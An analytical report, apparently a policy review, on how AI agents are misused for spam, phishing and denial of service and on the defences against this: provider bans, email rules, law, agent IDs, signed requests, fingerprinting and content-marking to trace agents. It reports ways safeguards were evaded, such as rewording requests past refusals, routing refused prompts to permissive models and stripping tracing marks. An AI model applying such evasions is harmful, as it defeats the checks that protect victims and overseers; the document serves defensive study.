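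OpenAI's February 2026 cases were still mostly of this kind. The fake dating agency attracted young Indonesian men through targeted social media advertisements, and a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed them on to human scammers. OpenAI thought the advertisements were a key reason people responded. Without them, the operation would probably have found far fewer victims.

Anthropic saw much more automation by September 2026. The Russian group had agents choose and register web addresses, prepare the servers, send the phishing emails and rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. It targeted more than 20 organisations, many in the Ukrainian government and military. Anthropic stressed that the techniques were familiar and that people still chose the targets. The two companies' findings are compatible, since Anthropic was describing its most striking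 cases, almost a year later. But they suggest that a provider now has more to gain by stopping an abusive account, because some groups use agents to do much of the work of an attack as well as to write the messages.

### Stolen accounts and keys

Every control based on a customer's identity fails when the abuser uses someone else's account. According to Anthropic, criminals can sell stolen API keys, run their own work at the owner's expense, and make the activity appear to come from the owner. In one case, a French-speaking attacker spent a month targeting European political parties, news media and related organisations using only stolen keys. In another, intruders used a single key for about three weeks. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Symantec found attackers running an agent on other people's AI access, which also let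 them avoid account bans.

Anthropic says thieves took these keys from its customers, not from its own systems. Customers often expose keys accidentally by leaving them in published code or mobile apps. Others fall for scams, such as one in which a criminal group advertised cheap access to Claude, answered buyers' requests with a different model and stole their login details.

A sudden change in how a key is used is the most promising sign that it has been stolen. If a key that has only been used to summarise insurance claims is suddenly used to produce hundreds of login pages, the provider can disable that key and call the owner without closing the account. Theft is harder to detect when the thief's requests resemble the owner's normal traffic, as the French-speaking attacker's did. Owners can limit the damage with spending caps and a separate key for each product, so that replacing one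 doesn't interrupt the others.

### Other providers and open-weight models

An abuser who loses access to one model can often switch to another. The dating-app studio used three models. Claude wrote the conversations, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for hired humans, and a third produced pictures. Anthropic alerted the other companies, but a studio organised this way could replace any one supplier without rebuilding the rest. The reseller that served biologists built software to send a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. A strict provider can therefore protect its own service while barely reducing the total amount of abuse.

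Users can also carry on after a model refuses to help them. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later progress reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, and mentioned models that the organisation ran on its own machines.

No provider can suspend someone who runs an open-weight model privately. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban on the account ended Claude's help with engineering, but the system kept running.

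Switching to a weaker model hampers phishing less than most crimes. GPT-4 already matched a professional writer in the university test by Bethany and colleagues, so a criminal who switches to an older or open model may still get emails that are nearly as good. All but one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved models below its most capable class, and the exception concerned copying Claude's abilities. Strict safeguards on the strongest models can do little about abuse that weaker models can carry out, but they matter more for long, automated campaigns, where a weaker agent is more likely to get stuck.

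### Verified access for security professionals

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program to limit how much stricter blocking hinders defenders. Approved security professionals can keep using its models for work that the new safeguards might otherwise block. Guru and colleagues say the company now uses this programme to handle riskier requests that both attackers and defenders make. This means the model does not have to judge claims of permission that it cannot check.

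Anthropic similarly decided that it could safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, because its classifiers could not reliably tell a medical researcher from a weapons researcher when both asked the same technical question.

Verification takes time, so an organisation that applies only once it has an emergency, like the one Hugging Face faced in July 2026, may get approval too late. An independent researcher or a small charity may also find it harder than a large security company to prove a professional need.

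A professional record is also imperfect evidence of good intentions. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into. Those rewards would make the person look like a successful security researcher. Providers therefore have to keep monitoring customers after approving them.

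Restricted access also gives criminals something new to steal. A Russian-speaking group broke into an AI company's testing system, stole its keys and then attacked about thirty other AI companies in four days. The group was looking for an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic and tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, but none worked.

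## Whether existing internet safeguards are enough

When an agent provider fails to stop an abusive customer, the customer's agent still has to get its messages or requests through systems that other companies run. Mail services, payment companies and web hosts were fighting automated abuse long before language models existed. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that these older defences, together with the way developers train models, remove much of the danger people fear from agents. Desai teaches business law and Riedl teaches computer science, both at Georgia Tech. Most of their article concerns shopping and contracts, but they apply the same reasoning to malicious users.

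### The argument

To change anything outside its own software, an agent usually has to send a request to another program through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for such requests. Whoever runs the other program decides which requests to accept.

Desai and Riedl give an example of an existing safeguard that stops an agent's mistake, even though nobody designed it with agents in mind. A historian tells an agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a copy for $24 million, a price that sellers' software once actually reached on Amazon, and orders it. The card company declines the charge because it exceeds the historian's credit limit.

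They reason similarly about an agent told to phone in a bomb threat. Services that let software make phone calls generally require an account, and paid ones also require a payment method, so the caller leaves a trail. Providers want to be able to trace crimes because others may refuse to deal with a service that becomes a source of them. Social networks also limit how fast software can use them, so people who run large numbers of fake profiles have to work hard to create or steal accounts.

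The model may also refuse a malicious request before it contacts any service, because developers train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. People who can program could already do most of what critics fear without an agent. Desai and Riedl conclude that agents may create specific new security problems, but defending against large automated attacks is a familiar task.

### Actions that need no permission

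A purchase requires approval from both the seller and the card company, and both can lose money if something goes wrong. Spam and denial-of-service attacks don't require such approval. Contact forms accept messages from strangers by design, and public websites serve pages to almost anyone. AkiraBot needed an account with OpenAI, but not with any of the 80,000 websites that accepted its advertisements. Exploiting the ChatGPT crawler flaw reportedly didn't require a login.

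The argument is therefore much stronger for shopping than for these abuses. It also depends on the company that can stop the harm having a reason to do so. A card company often bears the cost of fraud itself, whereas spam mainly harms recipients, who are not the sending company's customers. Sending companies still have some incentive to act, because mail services may block all mail from a server that sends too much spam.

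### Accounts and rate limits

An account identifies a person only as reliably as the service checks their identity. Desai and Riedl note that services commonly verify customers with an email address or a credit card before issuing an API key. A working email address is weak evidence of who owns it, and the reseller networks that Anthropic uncovered had opened thousands of accounts under false identities.

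Weak checks still raise an abuser's costs:

added cost per message = cost of an account ÷ messages sent before the service closes it

Suppose an account costs a dollar to obtain and the service closes it after 100 messages, which adds one cent per message. A spammer sending a million advertisements would pay $10,000, which could easily eliminate the profit. A criminal sending 100 spear phishing emails would pay a dollar, which is trivial compared with the proceeds of a single successful payment fraud. Rate limits also hinder high-volume abuse more than targeted abuse.

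Being able to trace an account doesn't stop the first message, but it helps the service close the account afterwards. It may also help the police find the account's owner, but only if the details are genuine and the owner lives somewhere the police can act. If the account is stolen, tracing it leads to another victim rather than the attacker.

### Rules for bulk email

Large mail services have some of the strictest rules on volume. Google and Yahoo began enforcing new requirements for bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft introduced similar ones for its consumer mail services in 2025. Google applies its full requirements to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, keep complaints low and make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing.

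Email authentication lets the receiving service check that a message comes from the domain in the sender line, such as a company's web address. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail, adds a digital signature to each message, and states what should happen to mail that fails the checks. This makes it much harder to forge a bank's address.

Google tells senders to keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%, or 30 complaints per 10,000 messages delivered to inboxes. This rule works well against AI-written spam because it depends on recipients' reports rather than the text. Recipients can still report messages when a model words each one differently, as AkiraBot's did.

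Google counts messages by domain, which also helps when many agents share one platform. The emails that the journalist Ernie Smith received from iLands agents all came from one domain, so a mail service could treat the whole platform as one bulk sender, even if each agent wrote only a few messages.

The rules do much less against phishing. A criminal who writes to 20 employees is far below the volume threshold, and Google's bulk requirements cover mail to personal accounts, not the company accounts that payment fraudsters usually target. Authentication also shows only which domain sent a message, not whether the sender is honest. In Symantec's test, Operator sent its email from a real Google account with the display name "IT Support", so it didn't need to forge an address. Email from a compromised account inside the victim's own company also passes authentication, because it comes from the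 company's real domain.

Complaint limits also depend on recipients reporting messages, and the survey by Francia and colleagues suggests that people report carefully tailored phishing less often.

The rules also miss spam sent through contact forms, because the website's own mail system usually delivers it. If the website's owner reports such a message as spam, the complaint may count against the website.

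An unsubscribe link mostly helps with senders who want to follow the rules, because someone running a fraud has no reason to honour an unsubscribe request. The iLands platform added such a link after its agents had annoyed people, which was a reasonable response from a business that had misjudged its product.

### Refusals and agents that use a browser

Desai and Riedl treat refusals as an important safeguard, writing that getting around a model's training takes clear intent and considerable skill. The tests of phishing agents don't support the claim about skill. Operator complied after Symantec's researchers changed their request, and Heiding and colleagues got past refusals easily. Refusals probably stop many casual attempts, but a user can usually try again.

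They also cite *Agents of Chaos* as evidence that bad behaviour by such agents began with malicious users and often took those users substantial effort. That result was almost inevitable, because the study's organisers had asked twenty researchers to make the agents misbehave. The finding is somewhat reassuring about malfunctions, but not about people who intend harm.

Agents that use a browser pose another difficulty for the argument. They can see a screen and control a mouse and keyboard, so they can use the same pages as a person and don't need an API. Desai and Riedl acknowledged this. They described such agents as still "relatively lacking in competence" but expected them to improve rapidly, and pointed out that the agents would still have to log in.

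This reply is partly right, since a browser agent avoids restrictions on APIs but not restrictions on accounts. Browser agents can also be slow. AI Village's agent needed 15 minutes per email. At that rate, an agent working all day would send 96, while Google limits a personal Gmail account to about 500 a day. One agent and one account could be enough for a spear phisher, who sends far fewer emails, but a spammer would need many of both and so would again face the cost of opening accounts.

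Account checks do not help when an agent works inside an account that its user legitimately owns, because the account has a normal history and is often used from a home computer. To treat agents differently from real customers, a website would first have to recognise them.

### Whether lower skill requirements matter

Desai and Riedl concede that agents might help "malicious non-programmers" do things they could not easily do before, but say these people would still need a model that won't refuse, access to the right tools and a way past the usual account checks.

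The concession matters because a defence that stops a fixed share of attacks lets more through when there are more attacks:

successful attacks = attempts × share that gets past the defences

If filters stop 99% of attempts and the number of attempts grows tenfold, ten times as many succeed. To keep the number of successes constant, the filters would have to stop 99.9%. How much harm agents add therefore depends on how many new attempts they bring and how quickly the defences improve. The long history of defences against spam and botnets doesn't show that the added harm will be small.

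The evidence so far suggests that agents help with some attacks more than others. Phishing kits and DDoS-for-hire services already sell to people who can't program, so agents make those attacks only a little easier. Agents could help more with spear phishing, where researching each target used to take skilled labour that no kit could fully replace.

### The user's legal liability

Using an agent doesn't give a criminal a new defence. The usual laws on spam, fraud and computer misuse apply to the person who directs the agent, much as they would if that person had written a script. In the United States, the main federal laws are these:

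| Abuse | Law | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | CAN-SPAM Act | Commercial email with false sender details or a misleading subject line, or without a postal address and a working way to opt out |
| Phishing | Wire fraud statute | Schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications |
| Denial of service | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Knowingly sending data or commands to a computer and so intentionally causing damage, which includes making a system unavailable |

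CAN-SPAM does not require prior consent, so an honest advertiser can lawfully send unsolicited email to American businesses if it follows the rules on identification and opting out. Spamhaus would still call the same mailing spam. European law generally requires consent before marketing email goes to individuals. Britain has its own offences of fraud and of impairing a computer's operation.

Intent is harder to prove when the user gave the agent only a vague goal. Someone who told an agent to earn money and didn't know it had started deceiving people would probably lack the intent that fraud requires. Civil rules on spam could still apply, because several don't require intent to deceive.

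When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument. Desai and Riedl, who describe the case, warn that treating agents as legal persons would help companies avoid liability.

Clear liability deters people only if somebody can identify them. The law on DDoS attacks is well established, yet the services that sell these attacks keep returning after police seize their websites.

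### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their intended use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily "high-risk", the category subject to most of its obligations. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. A general office assistant would not normally be high-risk, even if it could also send phishing email.

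The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that develop a system, companies that develop the underlying model, and "deployers", who use a system professionally. Deployers of high-risk systems must, for example, arrange human oversight and keep logs. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues found that the EU AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. Its more relevant duties fall on developers of general-purpose models, especially models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of these more powerful models must assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary code of practice sets out extensive measures to prevent misuse and protect the models from theft. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that agents widen the gaps in what model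 developers, agent builders and deployers know about one another's systems. A company with a duty to prevent misuse will find it hard to do so when another company holds the evidence.

The Act also bans purposefully deceptive AI techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. This could arguably cover an agent built for phishing. But the ban would do little to deter someone already committing fraud, so the Act is more likely to reduce phishing through its requirements for model developers.

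### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known court case about agents on other companies' websites concerns shopping, not spam or fraud against consumers. Customers of Perplexity, an AI search company, used the assistant in its Comet browser to buy things from Amazon through their own accounts. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself and that Perplexity would not stop when asked. In an October 2025 letter on Amazon's behalf, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) wrote that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued the following month, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

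Amazon and Perplexity also compete for shoppers' attention. Mondaq reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems while the case continues and ordered the company to destroy the data its agents had collected. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court found that an agent may break the law by entering a customer's account after the website has forbidden it, even with the customer's permission.

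The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that injunction on hold and then overturned it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site but never communicate with Amazon's servers. The judges therefore concluded that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA or the similar California law.

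The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation of the CFAA could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

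The August ruling is narrow. Cooley notes that the result might differ if an AI company controlled its agent more closely or if its own servers contacted the website. An agent service that runs its browser in the cloud could therefore face more legal risk than Comet. The ruling also left open claims based on contract or other civil wrongs. It depended on the meaning of "access", whereas the CFAA's rule on denial of service concerns causing damage, so the ruling does not protect someone who uses an agent to flood a website.

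It is unclear when the maker of a tool becomes responsible for what customers do with it. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but its maker also relayed their requests through many internet addresses, which made the requests harder to block. Goldman thinks courts may now look closely at how much a provider helps its users, and may reach inconsistent results.

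### Whether providers have more leverage than targets

Amazon's experience supports the opposing view, that agent providers can do more than the websites their agents visit. Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's agent, Comet, on 19 August 2025, and its complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity could have kept Comet off Amazon at any time. If one of the world's largest technology companies can't keep an unwelcome agent out for more than a day, a small shop has little chance of protecting its contact form.

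Desai and Riedl cite the March injunction to show that websites will want to know when an agent is visiting, and they say the outcome of the case matters less than this point. But the outcome matters a great deal to whether existing safeguards are enough, because a website that wants to know about an agent may have no technical or legal means of finding out.

Targets can block some agents, though. In September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, according to Constantin, so Amazon must have recognised it some other way. But Meta is a known company with a reputation to protect, whereas a malicious user would try harder to look like an ordinary customer.

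Providers can also see more of an attack than its targets can. A website's operator sees one message or one burst of requests, while the provider may see the same customer doing this to thousands of websites. By blocking that customer, the provider can protect all of them at once, including those that don't know they are targets. Providers can't do this when people run open-weight models privately.

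Mail services receive the abuse, but they can also set rules for senders. A rule from Google affects almost everyone who wants to send bulk email, because so many recipients use Gmail. Large networks that filter traffic for many websites have a similar advantage against DDoS attacks. Contact forms have no equivalent protection unless the site's owner uses a large website builder or filtering service, so controls by AI agent providers matter more there.

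Desai and Riedl don't rely on existing safeguards alone. They write that the companies behind agents must be responsible for their products, and they also propose training models to be loyal to the user and to disclose when they are acting on someone's behalf. Loyalty is meant to stop an agent from secretly favouring its maker's interests, for example by choosing a more expensive seller. It would not reduce deliberate abuse, because the user may be the criminal. Disclosure would be more useful to a target, particularly if it came with an agent identifier that showed whom to contact.

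## Identifying agents and tracing them to their users

A website owner who wants to complain about an agent has to know which company runs it, and that company then has to work out which customer was responsible. Agent identifiers and signed web requests provide some of this information when the company takes part. When it doesn't, the website owner can still look for technical signs that a visitor is an agent, and investigators can ask AI companies to search their logs for text that the agent has read.

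### What an identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would combine a unique string with information about the instance. The paper suggests starting with the system's safety documentation, a record of past incidents, and links to any agents that created the instance or that it created.

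They chose the session because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. For example, one may have a careless user while the other has been hijacked by an outsider. A website that could identify only the model would have to block everyone who uses that model.

The company running an agent would issue its ID, and the agent would send the ID with each request. Before relying on the ID, a website would need to know that nobody had altered it, that the named company had issued it, and that it belonged to the agent sending it. Encryption and digital signatures can confirm most of this, but the website still has to trust the company.

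A website could use the ID to block one agent, slow it down or excuse it from tests meant for humans. Chan and colleagues suggest still admitting agents without an ID, perhaps under tighter limits. The ID wouldn't have to name the user, because the company could keep its own record linking the ID to the user and disclose it only to the authorities.

### An agent that spams forums

Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that visits many websites to find recommendations for its user. It malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading services. The sites block its ID and notify the company that runs it. After several reports about the same ID, the company investigates and may shut the agent down and tell the user.

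A site can already block an internet address or cancel an API key, but the agent could carry on elsewhere. If it posted 30 messages on each of 200 forums, the messages would be a minor nuisance to each forum, but the company behind the agent could receive 200 reports about the same agent. The company might still ignore those reports.

The scenario assumes an honest user. If the user wanted the spam, some of the steps would still work:

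| Step | Honest user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presents its ID | Works | Works only if the user can't remove the ID |
| Sites notice the abuse | Works | Works |
| Sites block the ID | Stops the agent on those sites | Stops it until the user starts a new session |
| Sites notify the company | Works if the company responds | Works if the company responds |
| Company connects the reports | Works, because they share an ID | Works across sessions only if the company groups them by account |
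| Company shuts down the agent | Ends the problem | Ends one session, so the company must also suspend the account |
| Company tells the user | Lets the user fix the fault | Warns the abuser |

Whether the user can remove the ID depends on who runs the software. Operator ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have attached an ID to everything it did in Symantec's test. Whoever ran AkiraBot submitted the spam with private scripts and would have left the ID out.

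An ID also has to reach the victim. In Symantec's test, Operator sent its email through a Google account. Google could have received an ID from Operator, but the recipient would have seen only an email from that account unless Google passed the ID on.

Chan and colleagues also consider a malicious user who has an agent create sub-agents to make scam calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and ask the company running it for the user's details. Chan and colleagues admit that police could often find the user by tracing internet addresses, so IDs might only save time. They also admit that a scammer could choose a company that issues no IDs, and suggest that telephone companies require an ID before connecting an agent. This is practical for telephone companies, which already control who can make calls,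 but not for a website's open contact form.

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, a way of signing web requests, is the closest thing to an agent identifier in current use. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The draft is not yet a standard.

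The agent's provider creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The provider's software signs each request with the secret key and includes the published key's address and an expiry time. The receiving site fetches the published key and checks the signature, which only someone with the secret key could have made. Sites have otherwise relied on the name a bot gives, which anyone can copy, and on its internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with many other customers.

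A valid signature doesn't show what the user intends. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly objects that knowing a visitor's identity doesn't tell a site whether to let the visitor in.

Signatures are least informative for agents with many users. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes that agent as an "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. If one user spams a site, the signature identifies OpenAI but doesn't distinguish that user from the others. The site can complain to OpenAI, but blocking the signature would block all the agent's users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same problem.

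Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports a partial solution called a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data that is usually hard to recover from the code, so a site could block an account without learning whose it is. If the code stayed the same between sessions, it would also fix the main weakness of session IDs against malicious users.

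### Which companies sign and check requests

OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, Akamai, Cloudflare, Vercel and the security company HUMAN check these signatures automatically, which saves many website owners from having to do it themselves.

Google is more cautious about signing its agents' requests. It published instructions for checking its signatures in May 2026, according to its *Changelog*, but *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some of its agents use the method and that Google does not sign all of their requests. It advises sites to keep checking internet addresses as well as signatures.

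In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Rijo (2026) reports findings by the security company DataDome that Meta began signing a small share of its Muse assistant's requests around 12 October. Amazon had started blocking Muse the month before, complaining that it did not identify itself, but the timing alone doesn't show that the block prompted the change.

*Web Bot Auth*, a page by Fingerprint, which sells visitor identification, adds that Amazon's cloud business supports the method and that the agent companies Browserbase and Manus sign their requests. The large networks have therefore made signatures fairly easy to check, but only some agents sign their requests so far.

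### Recognising agents without a signature

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested whether websites could block or recognise six web agents. They built one unprotected site and nine with different defences, including CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools. Two sites combined several defences. An agent generally passed if it got into the site and submitted a form.

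Two of the six agents passed every defence with at least one of the models tested. The researchers used free tools and default settings, so a site with stricter settings might have stopped more agents.

The same agents were much easier to recognise than to block. For each visit, the researchers recorded the network address, how the visitor set up an encrypted connection, and the characteristics of its browser. They used these data to train a classifier to distinguish the agents from one another, from older automation software and from people. They trained it on 80% of 1,370 visits and tested it on the rest, repeating the process ten times.

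| Information used | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Browser | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

Agents on a user's own computer were harder to recognise from the first two kinds of information than agents in the cloud, because they shared the user's connection and often the user's browser. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to notice, because they produced combinations of characteristics that real browsers rarely have.

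The classifier's 99.3% score would probably be lower on a busy website. All the human visits in the test came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, using Chrome and Firefox, while a real site's visitors use thousands of combinations of devices and software. When most visitors are people, even a small error rate can mean that many of the flagged visits are human. If a site has 99,000 human visits and 1,000 agent visits a day, and the classifier mislabels 0.7% of each, it would flag 993 agent visits and 693 human ones, so about 41% of the flagged visits would be by people.

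The results will also become outdated quickly, because several of the tools changed noticeably during the four-month study. Fingerprinting identifies the product, not the person using it, so a site's operator could recognise an agent and still not know whether someone was using it to book a train ticket or to send spam.

Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that an agent in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. That is too pessimistic if Fayolle and colleagues' results hold on ordinary websites, but Loosemore's advice to limit consequential actions, whoever performs them, is sensible either way.

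### Tracing an agent through marked content

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the account behind an agent that doesn't identify itself. Their method relies on agents usually passing what they read to a model, whose provider may log the text along with the customer's account.

If an agent is running a romance scam, an authorised investigator can take over the victim's side of the conversation and include an unusual reference code in a reply. The agent sends the reply to its model, so the code appears in the model provider's log. The investigator gives the provider the code and the time, and the provider searches the sessions that were active then. In tests where nobody tried to remove the codes, the search found every one planted in a conversation.

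Because a criminal might filter out anything that looks like a code, the researchers can mark content through its meaning or style, such as the tone of a reply or the purpose of a web page. Each property is common, so the investigator secretly chooses a combination of them. The conversation test used a list of 30 properties, which gives 142,506 ways to choose five. The provider's software estimates which of the chosen properties appear in each session and reports a match if it finds enough of them.

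The researchers tested this on conversations, web pages and an agent attempting hacking exercises. They used five marks in each test and required three matches for conversations and four for web pages and hacking exercises. They also simulated an operator who reworded everything the agent read, and another who knew the full list of properties and tried to remove them.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after rewording | Found after targeted removal |
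|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The method was weakest in conversations, which many scams rely on. Using more marks helped. With nine marks, the search still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted removal, though the researchers may have used a different matching threshold for this comparison.

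Trying to remove the marks also made the agent worse at its task. In separate runs of the hacking exercises with six marks, the agent solved 39% of the challenges when nobody interfered and 17% when the simulated operator tried to remove the marks. It solved 46% without any marks, so the marks may have lowered its success rate.

False matches are a serious problem because a large provider has many sessions running at once. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active at the time, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches. The investigator could try again with new marks. If the errors were independent, the number of unrelated conversations matching both times would be

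10,000 × 0.015² ≈ 2

The chance of finding the right conversation both times would be 0.964², or about 93%. The provider could instead require more marks to match. With nine marks and a threshold of six, the false-match rate fell to 0.2%, but the search found only 79% of marked conversations.

Chocron and colleagues treat matches as leads to investigate, not as proof. They would accept requests only from authorised bodies, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, keep a record of each request, and have the provider review the matches before anyone acts on them.

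The evidence comes from laboratory tests, not from a provider's real traffic. A model generated the conversations, and a small model ran the hacking agent. In the tests on web pages and hacking, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

### Which abuses tracing could reach

Tracing might have worked on AkiraBot, which sent text from each target's website to OpenAI's model. A distinctive phrase on one of those websites could have ended up in OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI could then have found the account without the operator's files.

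A single phishing email is harder to trace. If the agent reads replies, an investigator can mark a reply. Otherwise, the investigator has to predict which web pages the agent will read about its next target and mark those in advance, and a wrong prediction produces no evidence.

Tracing could not have identified someone exploiting the ChatGPT crawler flaw, because the flood of requests did not depend on a model reading the pages. Tracing has the same limit with DDoS-for-hire services, because a botnet sends the traffic. Even if a model helped plan an attack, it might never read anything the target could mark.

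The method also works only if the provider keeps logs and is willing to search them. It can't trace an agent that uses an open-weight model on a private machine, and if an account was resold or stolen, it identifies only the reseller or the theft victim.

### Privacy and anonymity

An ID can expose a user without containing a name. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activities could reveal who is using it. Someone could steal the company's list linking IDs to accounts, or a government could demand it. Websites might also use IDs to rank people and unfairly refuse them service. Chan, Wei and colleagues add in a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), that reduced anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

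The 2024 paper's response is that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and disclose it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This would hide the user's name from ordinary websites, but not from the intermediary or from a government that could compel disclosure. The paper also suggests requiring IDs only for consequential activities, such as moving large sums of money or contacting people. Sending spam or phishing messages would then require an ID, but reading a public web page would not.

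Account codes involve a similar tradeoff. If a user has the same code on every website, the sites can combine their reports of abuse, but they can also track the user. If the code differs on each site, tracking is harder, but only the agent provider can connect the reports. The second design seems better for most purposes, because the provider is the one that can suspend the account.

Chocron and colleagues avoid permanent identifiers by having investigators request a search only after an agent has caused harm. The provider runs the search, so the investigator doesn't see unrelated conversations. But the provider has to keep records of what its customers' agents read, and its software has to scan many innocent people's sessions to find one culprit.

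### Stolen keys and small developers

Someone who steals a provider's signing key can send abusive traffic in that provider's name. Chan and colleagues warn that misused IDs could lead to accusations against innocent people who lack the expertise to defend themselves. They say investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Meunier and Major's draft provides no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. A provider can stop publishing the key, but websites that have saved a copy will accept it until that copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which limits how long someone can reuse a copied signature, but a thief with the key can make new ones.

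ID requirements could also exclude people who run their own agents, or push them towards large companies' services. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs automatically, on the model of Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. Web Bot Auth is already fairly open, since a developer needs only a pair of keys and somewhere to publish one of them. Meunier and Major point out that using it is cheaper than buying a dedicated block of internet addresses.

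Small developers may still depend on large companies to accept their signatures. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents" and a separate programme for "verified bots" that meet its policy. Even if a developer signs every request correctly, website operators might admit only the agents they already know.

Abusers can also use an open system, publishing a key at a new address after a site blocks the old one. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say that the protocol is for honest clients who want websites to recognise them. However, a new address has no record of good behaviour, so a website can treat it more cautiously than one it has known for years.

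### Agents that don't take part

IDs and signatures do not directly restrain someone who uses unsigned software. Chan and colleagues expect that pressure from websites, governments and large companies will lead more people to take part. They compare IDs with HTTPS, which encrypts web connections and became normal partly because browsers warned people about sites without it.

The comparison is imperfect because most human visitors also send unsigned requests, so a website that rejected every unsigned request would turn them away. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a bot or has something to hide.

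Chan and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper that websites offer agents separate channels with looser limits than the pages meant for people. The channels could require an ID, and honest developers would have a reason to use them because their agents would work faster. But a spammer whose script already works on the ordinary contact form would have little reason to switch.
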